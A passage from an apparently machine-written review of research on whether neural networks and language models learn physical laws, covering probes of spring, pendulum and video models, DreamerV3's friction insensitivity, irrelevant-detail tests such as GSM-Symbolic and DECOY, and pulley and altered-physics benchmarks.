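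Kantamneni and colleagues proposed four criteria for saying that a network uses a method. The method's coefficients should be readable from the network's activations, and networks that encode them better should predict better. The coefficients should also account for most of the variation in some activations, and changing the encoded coefficients should change the output as the method predicts.

| Evidence from undamped springs | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
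|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score for the coefficients (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of activation variance that the coefficients account for | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the intervention | 44% | 44% | 72% |

The researchers intervened by replacing a layer's activations with ones rebuilt from the coefficients alone. They also rebuilt the activations with a different time step, to see if the network would predict as though the data had that time step. The matrix exponential again worked best. The other two methods' middling scores may be by-products of the network using the matrix exponential, which is itself a sum of Taylor terms. However, "guessing" here means always predicting the dataset's average, which should be easy to beat, and seven of the 25 networks did not beat it.

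The evidence was much weaker for damped springs. All three sets of coefficients together accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the activations, so the networks may have used some other method. They still generalized well: networks trained only on springs that oscillate as they settle could also predict the motion of springs so heavily damped that they never oscillate. The two kinds of curve look quite different but obey the same equation, so the networks probably were not just copying familiar shapes.

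Whether this counts as physics or as continuing a curve is less clear than it sounds. Every undamped spring satisfies

x(t + Δt) = 2 cos(ω₀Δt) x(t) − x(t − Δt),

and a network can usually fit the one unknown coefficient from three earlier positions, with no notion of mass, stiffness or force. That is a general mechanism for free springs, since it works at any frequency and from any starting point. But put a wall in the way and it would carry the mass straight through.

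### Video models that copy the nearest example

The other early study concerns video models, not language models. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on up to 3 million simulated clips of balls that move steadily, collide or fall in a parabola. Given three frames of a clip, the generators produced the rest. The researchers then compared the balls' velocities in the generated frames with those in the simulator.

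For steady motion, the largest of the standard models had an average velocity error of 0.012 on speeds and sizes within the training range. This is nearly perfect, since measuring the true videos the same way gives an error of 0.010. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. The training speeds ran from 1 to 4 units, and the new ones were below 0.8 or above 4.5. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

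The models' mistakes suggest that they matched the opening frames to a similar training clip and continued that clip. When Kang and colleagues trained a model on fast balls moving in both directions and then showed it a slow ball moving right, the ball sometimes turned around. A model trained only on rightward motion never did this. In another test, the training clips contained red balls and blue squares. When shown a moving red square, the model turned it into a ball. This pattern held in all 1,400 test cases. Colour mattered most in the matching, followed by size, velocity and shape, perhaps because a change of colour alters the most pixels.

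Simple lookup doesn't explain everything, however. The models correctly handled speeds missing from the training data when the gap in the training range was narrow. They also handled some sequences of events they hadn't seen in training. Half of one training set showed two balls colliding, and the other half showed a red ball bouncing off a wall. When two balls then collided near a wall, the model correctly drew the collision and the second ball's rebound. But when the bouncing clips in the training set contained no red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished after the collision.

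Kang and colleagues also found that adding a written description of the starting state made errors outside the training range considerably worse. They tested a video generator with a text encoder attached, so the result is weak evidence of how a language model would handle the same problem.

Newer video models still have trouble with events such as an object's release or impact. *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026) compared the first thing that happens in generated videos with what people expected, using 11 release scenes and nine impact scenes. One model, Cosmos-Predict-2.5, scored 0.01 out of 1 on the release scenes because it often generated no motion. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes more generally that video generators capture patterns that correlate with physics, such as objects falling, but don't enforce physical laws.

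Part of the trouble may be extracting positions from pixels. *LaWM* (2026) describes a network with a built-in physical principle that predicts real videos in which pendulum lengths, launch speeds and other quantities fall outside the training range. Its error over all types of motion was 0.465, against 0.762 for the best competing system. When every predictor received the same coordinates, the best competitor's error fell to 0.470. Most of the network's advantage therefore seems to have come from how it extracts positions from the video, and very little from the built-in physics.

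### What video models encode about motion

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of networks that learn from videos with parts hidden. The researchers trained probes on the networks' internal activity to tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. In V-JEPA 2, the probes did little better than guessing in the early layers, then jumped to about 85 to 95 percent accuracy a third of the way through the network. The direction of a moving ball also became readable there, while its speed was readable much earlier.

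The video networks don't seem to keep one record of each object's velocity and use it for every question, as a physics engine (the kind of program that computes motion in video games) would. The activation patterns for direction and for impossible events barely overlapped. Both tasks did rely on some of the same attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different places and times. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed attention between nearby patches of video in this part of the network, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78 to 62 percent. Recognising objects in still images was almost unaffected.

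They also tried to steer the encoded direction towards a chosen angle. Editing the activations along a single line left the direction more than 80 degrees off target, while editing along dozens of lines brought it within half a degree. They measured this with a probe rather than from a predicted video, so the experiment doesn't show that the network would then predict that the ball moves in the new direction. They did not test how the networks represent contact between objects.

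### A pendulum network that encodes energy without using it

Energy is an attractive quantity to look for, because it stays constant as a frictionless pendulum swings. For a pendulum of unit mass and length, it is

E = ½θ̇² − g cos θ,

where θ is the angle from the vertical and g is the strength of gravity. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained small networks to predict the pendulum's next state from its current one. A linear probe read the energy from the activations with an R² of 1.00.

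To test whether the network used this energy, they replaced the part of the activations that encoded it with the value from another swing and ran the network for one step. They correlated the change in the output with the difference in energy between the two swings. The correlation was −0.01, where 1 would mean that the output followed the substituted energy and 0 that there was no relation. When they trained a new output on the same activations to predict how high the pendulum would swing, which depends directly on its energy, the correlation was 0.97.

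The network could predict the next state without using energy because the angle and velocity already determine it. Energy alone isn't enough, since a pendulum moving through its lowest point can have the same energy as one that has stopped at the top of its swing, even though their next states differ. A 1 kg ball moving at 2 m/s has 2 joules of kinetic energy whether it bounces back from the wall at full speed or passes through it, so a model could keep the ball's energy constant and still get the collision wrong.

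The experiment's two main scores, 0.97 and zero, make it look more conclusive than it is. Liao and Cao trained the second output to depend on energy, so the 0.97 mainly confirms that their swap can detect such a dependence. A more conservative estimate of the same score was only 0.17. The zero could also hide a real effect. If the output is the pendulum's velocity, extra energy should raise it on a swing to the right and lower it on a swing to the left, and the two changes would cancel out in the correlation. Liao and Cao also report a correlation of −1.02 for the momentum of a spring system, which is impossible because a correlation can't be below −1, so the exact figures call for some caution.

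The same pattern appeared in a much larger network, with 158 million parameters, that other researchers had trained to predict fluid flow. Its activations encoded kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92. Swapping the energy gave a score of 0.06 for the network's own prediction and 0.85 for a newly trained output.

Liao and Cao also showed that the difference matters in practice by testing twelve networks on a task that had a shortcut. A probe could read the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve, but when the shortcut stopped working, six fell to 14 percent accuracy and the other six stayed at 100 percent. The swapping test separated the two groups in advance. Its scores had a correlation of 0.97 with later accuracy, but because the networks formed two such distinct clusters, the correlation adds little beyond the fact that the test sorted them correctly.

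### A simulated walker on a slippery floor

In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that current learned simulators make kinematic predictions. A *kinematic* prediction continues an object's position, velocity and acceleration, while a *dynamic* one accounts for what produces the motion, such as mass, friction and contact.

They tested DreamerV3, a system that learns to control a body partly by practising in its own predictions, on a simulated two-legged walker. They varied the floor's friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value, gave the system five observations and had it predict the rest of a 64-step sequence, about 1.6 seconds. For each step they computed

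‖next state − current state continued at constant velocity‖²

and averaged the results. For the ball approaching a wall, this score would be zero at every step except the bounce. For the walker, they used the height and vertical velocity of its body.

In the physics simulation, halving the friction raised the score by about 16 percent. In DreamerV3's predictions, friction made no detectable difference, even though the walker's reward for walking well fell from about 650 to 200 on the slipperiest floors. The simulated motion also had sharp spikes when a foot hit the ground, and their timing shifted with the friction. The predicted motion had no such spikes, only a brief disturbance at the start followed by a smooth curve.

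Schäfer and colleagues ran several controls. Two more training runs gave the same flat result, as did training the controller on predictions of 64 steps instead of 15. Noise in the joint readings did change the predictions, so the system was sensitive to some changes. The most important control varied the friction during training, since a system that has only walked on one floor has had no chance to learn about others. Its predictions still didn't respond to friction, but the response in the physics simulation was about half as strong as before, and the difference between the predictions and the simulation was no longer statistically clear.

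The word "kinematic" doesn't quite fit these results. A system that continued the motion at constant velocity would score zero, but over 64 steps DreamerV3 scored about 30 times higher than the real physics, so its predictions departed further from constant velocity than the real walker did. The flat response to friction is also hard to interpret. Low friction raised the real score by less than 0.0001, and an effect that small would be undetectable in DreamerV3's average score of 0.0026, which had an uncertainty of about 0.0006 either way. The missing footfalls are better evidence, because they show directly that the predictions left out contact.

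The five observations may also have contained too little information about friction. They cover an eighth of a second, less than one stride, and the walker may not have slipped yet. So the experiment shows that DreamerV3's predictions didn't reflect friction under these conditions, but not that the model can't represent friction.

### Springs described to a language model

The spring, pendulum and walker networks each learned a narrow task from numbers, and the video networks learned from clips, so their failures don't show that a language model would fail in the same way. The closest evidence on a language model comes from Song, Bae and colleagues' *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025). They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-14B the positions of three masses joined in a row by two springs, written as text. The model had no extra training for this and had to continue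 the series from the prompt alone.

The model saw between 32 and 512 past steps and forecast the next 32. It only had to predict the motion of the third mass, since the researchers supplied the true positions of the other two at every step. With a longer history, the forecasts improved and individual activations correlated more strongly with the system's kinetic and potential energy. These correlations were strongest in the middle layers, and were higher in 20 successful forecasts than in 20 failed ones.

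However, a model's activations can correlate with energy just because the model is following the shape of the curve. A single spring of stiffness k that swings out to a distance A has total energy ½kA², so a model that continues the wave by tracking its height will have activations that correlate with energy, whether or not it represents energy. Song and colleagues compared energy with position, velocity and their squares, but those change throughout each swing, so the comparison doesn't rule out the height of the wave as the explanation. The correlation could also arise by chance, because total energy is constant within each trajectory. 20 trajectories therefore supply only 20 different values, and some of the model's thousands of activations will happen to match them. The researchers found no such match with random numbers, but that rules out chance only if the random numbers also stayed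 constant within each trajectory.

To test whether the model used these activations, they calculated how strongly small changes in each one would affect the log-probability of the predicted digits. In successful forecasts, the middle-layer activations that correlated more with energy also tended to have more influence. Failed forecasts mostly showed no such relation. This is some evidence that the model used the activations, but it is weaker than evidence from an intervention. The failed forecasts had also mostly collapsed to a nearly constant value, so this compares working forecasts with broken ones rather than two ways of forecasting.

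The swap that Liao and Cao used could be tried on Qwen3-14B, perhaps along many directions at once, because the video networks spread their information about motion so widely. A simpler test, which needs no access to activations, would be to state in the prompt that a wall stands just beyond the third mass's earlier positions and check whether the mass stops there in the model's forecast. The model would have to answer without writing out any working. Otherwise it could apply the textbook rule for a bounce step by step, and the test would not show how it continues a series of numbers.

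## Textbook physics problems with an irrelevant detail added

A wall in a ball's path changes where the ball goes, but someone who works from the laws of motion can ignore the wall's temperature. Textbook exercises rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need, so a model could do well on them by finding a use for every number in the question. To look for this shortcut, researchers use an invariance test in which they add a detail that doesn't affect the answer.

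### Kiwis that were smaller than average

Researchers first used this method widely on arithmetic word problems. Song and colleagues' survey of reasoning failures reprints an example that Freda Shi and colleagues published in 2023. The task is to find Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years. A language model correctly answered 24, but failed when the problem also included the irrelevant fact that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age.

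Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built *GSM-Symbolic*, a larger test based on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers. For a harder version, they also added a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

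The added clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9 to 63.1 percent, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from 92.7 to 77.4 percent. The accuracy of Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7 to 18.0 percent. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

They also based this on a smaller drop when they changed only the names and numbers. That evidence has held up less well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of those eight. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses.

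The clauses have a different problem. A reader may reasonably think the small kiwis matter because the question mentions them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether this explains the drop in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their clauses, so the post used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. With all 945, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then screened the clauses and judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

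This is good evidence that the large drops depended on the choice of clauses. But using a language model as the judge is a little circular, since a clause that leads one model to a wrong calculation may also be classified as relevant by another. One rejected clause mentioned that an item had been on sale for €12 "last month", which most people would ignore when asked about today's price. A second, more lenient screening kept 36 percent of the clauses, and there was still no detectable drop, so the circularity probably doesn't explain the whole result.

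Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the original errors either. One question gave the current prices of school supplies, mentioned that they had been 10 percent lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10 percent and answered $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave two small models eight solved examples whose solutions ignored a clause like this. If the models had only misjudged what the questioner wanted, the examples should have helped, but Llama3-8B did no better and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

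### A floor area beside a kinetic energy

A computer can check which quantities a physics equation contains, so there is no need to argue over whether each added clause is relevant. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, used this to build DECOY, a set of 155 problem families. Each family has four prompts that differ in one detail and have the same correct answer.

Their first example is an object with a mass of 2 kg moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10 m². Its kinetic energy is

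E = ½mv² = ½ × 2 × 6² = 36 J.

The other three prompts give floor areas of 20, 40 and 80 m². A symbolic solver, a program that does algebra, rearranges the governing equation to give the answer and lists the remaining variables, here m and v. The floor area isn't among them, so it can't change the answer. The program also checks that the formula gives the stated number.

This certificate covers only the equation. Someone still has to choose an equation that matches the question, and the solver can't detect wording that a reader would find ambiguous. Mishra and colleagues plan to have people check this but have not yet done so. Their prompts tend to be clearer than the kiwi problem. For instance, when they mention a second machine, they state that it is mechanically isolated from the first.

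Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36.0 J to all four versions of the kinetic energy question. But the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 nats lower with a floor area of 80 m² than with 10 m², so its probability was lower by a factor of e^1.03, or about 2.8.

DECOY's sensitivity score is the largest such drop in a family:

S = max over j of [log p(y* | base prompt) − log p(y* | prompt j)],

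where y* is the correct answer, the base prompt is the first version, and j runs over the other three. A family counts as sensitive if S is at least 0.5 nats. A fall in probability from 90 to 54 percent would just qualify. The researchers fixed this threshold before training any probes.

The families use three types of detail. The table gives the results for Qwen.

| What changes | Example | Families scored | Sensitive | Average score (nats) |
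|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant variable | A wall's temperature in a question about force | 35 | 12 | 0.52 |
| A distractor in the same units as the answer | The torque of a separate machine | 100 | 53 | 1.33 |
| The units of the given quantity | 200 W written as 0.2 kW | 5 | 5 | 9.02 |

The change of units is relevant to the problem, since the model has to convert 0.2 kW to answer in watts. High scores with this change may just reflect the extra step.

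Qwen was sensitive on 70 of the 140 families scored (50.0 percent) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32 (22.9 percent). Both models were sensitive on 25 families. Mishra and colleagues conclude that sensitivity is a property of the model-problem pair. But if the two models' sensitivities were unrelated, they would overlap on only about 16 families, so some problems seem to cause sensitivity in both models.

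The score reflects any dependence on the changed detail, including erratic dependence. Because it takes the largest of three drops, random variation pushes it upward. If the four log-probabilities varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.6 nats, the average score would be about 0.5. An ideal solver would still score zero, so a high score shows that the model departs from the ideal, but not that it follows a particular wrong rule.

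### When the distractor nearly equals the answer

Among same-unit distractors, those very close to the right answer caused the largest drops. In one family of problems, a force of 20 N acts at 60 degrees on a lever arm of 0.4 m, and the distractor is the torque produced by a separate machine. The correct torque is 0.4 × 20 × sin 60° = 6.928 N·m.

| Torque of the separate machine (N·m) | Qwen's answer (N·m) | Log-probability of the correct answer |
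|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 13.86 | −45.5 |
| 6.9 | 6.84 | −55.6 |
| 10.0 | 8.0 | −45.0 |
| 14.0 | 8.0 | −46.5 |

Qwen's score of 10.03 nats is the drop in log-probability between the first two rows, but Qwen got all four prompts wrong. The answer 8.0 comes from multiplying the force by the lever arm and ignoring the angle. A log-probability of −45.5 is a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, so the distractor lowered the probability of an answer Qwen was already extremely unlikely to give. Qwen's answer was also closest to the correct one on the prompt with the lowest log-probability. Llama answered 8 every time but still counts as sensitive, with a score of 2.00.

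The log-probability may have collapsed because 6.928 begins with the digits of the distractor, 6.9. A model that tends to copy the distractor would assign a high probability to a unit after the 9 and a very low one to the correct digit, 2. The collapse would then result from how the model writes out a number and reveal little about its confidence in the physics. The score applies to one exact string, so even a shift from "36.0 J" to "36 J" could look like a loss of confidence.

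Simple copying explains the results for another family of prompts less well. In these, a 2 kg object moves at 3 m/s around a circle of radius 1 m, which takes a force of 18 N, and the temperature of a nearby wall varies. When the temperature was 18 °C, the log-probability of the correct answer fell by 2.30 nats. A model that copied numbers from the prompt should have assigned 18 a higher probability, unless the copied 18 again competed with a different way of writing it. Perhaps the model had learned that a number already assigned to something else is unlikely to be the answer. Here too, Qwen was wrong on every prompt, answering 6.0 N.

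Near matches also don't explain most of the sensitivity. Across the 100 families with same-unit distractors, the correlation between closeness and score was only 0.07, and 80 m² is not close to 36 J. The kinetic energy family shows that an irrelevant number can affect the probability of an answer that the model gets right. The larger figures, however, come at least partly from problems that Qwen couldn't solve.

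### Comparing a probe with cheaper predictors

Mishra and colleagues next tested whether they could use Qwen's activations to predict which families would be sensitive. They took the activations at layer 18 of 28, at the last token of the prompt, and averaged them over each family's four versions. They then trained a linear probe on 134 of the 135 families and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested every family.

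They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sensitive family gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe reached 0.760. A classifier given only the words of the prompt reached 0.651, so the probe seems to detect something the model has computed.

However, a signal that is much easier to compute did nearly as well. A simple classifier reached 0.727 using the *entropy* of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread across tokens, and so how uncertain the model is about what to write next. The probe's advantage of 0.033 had a 95 percent interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so it could easily be zero.

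| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict correct answers | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.727 |
| Comparing the outputs of two versions | 0.668 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.480 |

The probe and the entropy baseline scored almost the same, so the activations may encode general uncertainty rather than a record of the model being distracted, and uncertain answers may be easier to disturb. The success of the probe trained on correctness also supports this explanation. Some of the signal may be more specific, because the sensitivity probe still reached 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of its score that correctness explained.

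A comparison with entropy tests whether the activations provide information beyond what is already available from the output, which Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do not test. Mishra and colleagues recommend this comparison as standard practice, which is probably the study's most useful lesson.

There is also little evidence that the probe would work in new areas of physics. When the researchers left out one whole domain at a time (mechanics, circuits or thermodynamics), the probe scored 0.750, but probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.734. Shuffled labels should give a score of about 0.5, so the high average suggests that the procedure itself inflates the results. In the main test, 71 percent of the held-out families also had a close structural relative in the training data.

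A final test used 15 families built after the probe was trained. A version of the probe that read layer 16 reached 0.820 across all 15, but only 0.667 among the five with same-unit distractors and 0.688 among the ten with changed units. Much of its success came from telling these two types apart, because it gave high scores to the changed-unit families, and most of those were sensitive.

### Knocking out four attention heads

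To look for a cause, Mishra and colleagues disabled four of Qwen's *attention heads*, the parallel units that move information between positions in the text. All four are in layer 16. They tested this on 20 strongly sensitive families with same-unit distractors and measured

recovery = (original score − score after the knockout) / original score.

A recovery of 0 means that the knockout changed nothing, and 1 means that it eliminated the drop. The average was 1.870. For a family with an original score of 2 nats, a recovery of 1.87 would give a new score of −1.74, so the correct answer would be at least 1.74 nats *more* likely on the other three prompts than on the base prompt. The knockout therefore reversed the distractor's effect instead of removing it. Capping each family's recovery at 1 gives an average of 0.969, but this average no longer shows that the irrelevant number still influenced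 the output.

The controls show that these heads matter. Random changes of the same size gave a recovery of 0.021, and the same knockout in another layer gave 0.374. Substituting activations from a stable family that also had a distractor gave 0.590, so perhaps a third of the effect isn't specific to sensitivity. The knockout didn't damage the model in general, since accuracy on 40 other families rose from 70.0 to 71.3 percent. A single head accounted for nearly all of the effect.

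The result didn't carry over to the other models. In Llama, a similar knockout gave an average recovery of 1.748, but the interval ran from −3.461 to 6.653 because the ratio becomes unstable when the original score is small. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger reasoning model, the recovery was 0.086. Other heads might serve the same function in those models, but the evidence for a localised mechanism comes only from Qwen.

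### A number to copy or a wrong plan

DECOY's scores can't distinguish between two possibilities. A model could compute ½mv² by a general mechanism while the other numbers in the prompt slightly raise the probability of wrong answers. Its confidence would then depend on the floor area even though its method was sound. Or it could have a heuristic such as "use every number" that is too weak to change its answer to an easy question but strong enough to change its answer to a harder one.

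A direct check would be to score the distractor as an answer too. If a tendency to copy the distractor is responsible, "80 J" should gain probability as "36 J" loses it. If the model instead uses the floor area in the calculation, the results of particular wrong formulas should gain probability. A paired test in which the mass changes would also help, because a model that ignored every number in the prompt would look perfectly stable on DECOY.

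Word problems provide better evidence of a wrong plan. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, compared misleading clauses with neutral ones of about the same length that contained the same numbers. They found 346 pairs in which Llama-3.3-70B was right with the neutral clause and wrong with the misleading one. The model could have copied the same numbers from either version, so the wording must have made the difference.

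They then copied the activations for the question from the neutral version into the misleading one. Copying them at any layer up to 22 of 80 fully restored the probability of the correct answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Their other experiments suggest that the model selects the operations between these layers and fills in the numbers around layer 40. The misleading clause therefore seems to make the model select the wrong operations, as when it subtracts the small kiwis.

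Doubling the output of 134 attention heads in these layers corrected 51 percent of the wrong answers. Doubling the output of a similar number of random heads elsewhere corrected 19 percent, so almost any disturbance could fix some of the errors. Doubling the output of the heads that seemed to push *towards* the wrong plan also corrected 33 percent, which makes it hard to assign each group a clear role. Still, turning every clause into an operation fully counts as a shortcut, because it works on ordinary exercises and gives predictable wrong answers when a clause is irrelevant. The shifts in DECOY may be a weaker form of this shortcut, but Mishra and colleagues have not shown that.

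### Distractors for models that write out their reasoning

DECOY takes all its scores just after the prompt, before the model has written any working. This matters most for the DeepSeek model, which was sensitive on 27.1 percent of families and stable on 36 of the 53 same-unit families that affected Qwen. These figures don't measure how often a distractor would affect its answer after it had reasoned. All three models are also small and date from 2024 or early 2025.

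Written reasoning seems to reduce the effect of irrelevant details but not eliminate it. *DAGGER* (2026) added such details to maths problems in Bangla. Accuracy fell by up to 40.7 percentage points for models given ordinary step-by-step prompting, and by 14.2 to 19.9 points for reasoning models, which used about five times as many tokens. In *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), when five irrelevant clues were added to logic puzzles, the share that OpenAI's o3-mini solved fell by only 3 percentage points overall, but by about 15 points on large puzzles.

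The broadest recent test is less encouraging. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Accuracy fell from 66.5 to 55.1 percent for models that reason by default, and from 44.3 to 30.4 percent for models with no reasoning mode. Because the two drops are statistically indistinguishable, Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection. In relative terms, though, the reasoning models lost about a sixth of their correct answers and the others nearly a third. The comparison also includes only five models with no reasoning mode.

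These losses are much larger than the 0 to 2 points in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*. The economics problems are harder, which may make a distractor more likely to change the answer. Akimitsu also compared each passage with no passage, so some of the loss could come from the extra length, which Qu and Gomes controlled for with their neutral clauses. And because Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that they stay out of training data, readers can't easily judge whether the passages are as irrelevant as intended. Giving DECOY's certified prompts to current reasoning models and grading the final answers would avoid much of that doubt.

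## Unfamiliar physics: pulley diagrams in code and worlds with other laws

A kinetic energy problem with a floor area added is still a textbook problem. To test models on less familiar problems, some researchers present ordinary mechanics in an unusual form, and others change the laws of physics.

### Pulleys described in code

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested models on pulley systems, which psychologists have long used to study how people reason about machines. A pulley system lets someone lift a weight with less force by pulling the rope further. Its *mechanical advantage* (MA) is

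MA = distance the hand moves / distance the weight moves.

Without friction or stretching, the force needed to lift a weight is the weight divided by the mechanical advantage (MA). With an MA of 2, a person can lift a 100 N weight with a force of 50 N, but must pull two metres of rope to raise it by one metre.

In a simple system with a single rope, the mechanical advantage (MA) equals the number of rope sections that hold up the weight, because each carries an equal share. More pulleys often mean more of these sections, but a pulley fixed to the ceiling may only redirect the rope so that the person can pull down instead of up. If a 100 N weight hangs from a pulley in a loop of rope, two sections hold it up, and the person needs to pull with 50 N. A model that counts pulleys would change its answer when redirect pulleys are added, even though the force needed is still 50 N.

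| Redirect pulleys | All pulleys | Rope sections holding the weight | Force needed | True MA | Answer from counting pulleys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50 N | 2 | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 50 N | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 50 N | 2 | 3 (wrong) |

Robertson and Wolff designed ten systems, two for each MA from 1 to 5, and made three versions of each by adding redirect pulleys. They also varied the ceiling height, pulley radius and rope thickness, which don't affect the MA, for a total of 810 diagrams. The models received the diagrams only as TikZ code, which describes a drawing as a list of shapes and coordinates. Robertson and Wolff made the listings equally long by adding shapes unconnected to the system, so the models couldn't infer the answer from the length.

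GPT-4o gave the right MA 26.1 percent of the time, and Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4 were right 23 to 24 percent of the time. Randomly guessing a number from 1 to 5 would be right 20 percent of the time on average, although the prompt didn't mention that range. The models' estimates tracked the number of pulleys more closely than they tracked the MA. In a regression that included both, GPT-4o's estimate rose by 0.46 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the pulley count, but by only 0.14 for the same increase in the MA. For the other three models, the effect of the MA was close to zero or slightly negative. Rope thickness and ceiling height had no detectable effect, so the models weren't reacting to every number in the code.

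The redirect pulleys weaken the link between pulley count and MA but don't remove it, so a model that counts pulleys still gives estimates that correlate with the true values. The 810 diagrams contain only 30 different arrangements of rope and pulleys, so the small margin over guessing rests on less evidence than the roughly 4,000 trials per model suggest.

In a second study, the models had to say which of two systems had the greater MA. One system worked, and the other had the same parts in random positions, so counting pulleys could not help. The models chose the working system 80.7 percent of the time. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.8. Claude did best, with 92 percent, but the working system was on the right in 110 of its 150 trials, so always answering "right" would have scored 73 percent. Weighting the two sides equally gives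 Claude 87 percent, still far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The models' explanations were less accurate than their choices. GPT-4's explanation for a correct choice was typically that the working system had more pulleys, though both had the same number. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models had some representation of the system that didn't appear in their explanations. A simpler possibility is that the models detected mismatched coordinates. In the code for a working system, a rope ends where a pulley begins, and random placement breaks this pattern. A model could detect the break without representing how a rope transmits force.

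The third study removed this cue by using broken systems that looked properly connected but transferred no force from the rope to the weight. GPT-4o chose correctly 55.3 percent of the time (F1 0.46) and Claude 46.3 percent (F1 0.38). Each pair appeared in both left-right orders. A model that could tell which system worked should have done well on the same pairs in both orders, but the correlation between orders was −0.28 for each model, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

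The results fit a model that counts pulleys and detects obviously disordered layouts. But they don't show that the models got the mechanics wrong, because reconstructing a layout from coordinates is also hard. A description in words, such as "the rope runs from the ceiling, under pulley A and up to the hand", would test the mechanics without that step.

All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have published a retest with newer ones. Robertson and Wolff share the diagrams only on request, to keep them out of training data. The closest recent evidence comes from *MechReasoner* (2026), which tests qualitative reasoning about other mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored 60.9 percent on it, and the older GPT-4.1 scored 5.2 percent. In all six types of task, GPT-5.5 still scored 20 to 75 percentage points lower on the most complex mechanisms than on the simplest.

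*MechBench* (2026) covers parallel mechanisms, in which several linkages move one platform together. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96 out of 100 on standard questions and 60 on harder analysis and design tasks. On 214 questions about how a platform can move, all its answers passed the checks on the number and general type of motions, but only 23.8 percent passed a strict check of the exact motions. Newer models have clearly improved on mechanical problems, but these tests don't show whether they would still count pulleys.

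### A world where force sets speed

In a changed-rule test, a recalled answer is wrong. For example, 27 + 15 is 42 in base 10 but 43 in base 9. The usual reference for such tests is *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to mechanics. Under Newton's second law, F = ma, a steady force makes an object accelerate. In Zhang's first world the law is F = mv, so a steady force produces a steady speed. Suppose a force of 10 N acts for three seconds on a 2 kg block that starts at rest.

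| Time | Speed if F = mv | Speed if F = ma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 2 s | 5 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 3 s | 5 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Just after the force stops | 0 m/s | 15 m/s |

The laws happen to agree at one second, so a question about that moment couldn't reveal which one a model used.

The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster, smoke rises because its natural place is above, and a cart needs a continuous push to keep moving. In the third, Decay World, measured quantities lose 1 percent of their value every second. A pendulum's swing, the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the radius of an orbit all shrink at this rate, without friction or any other cause.

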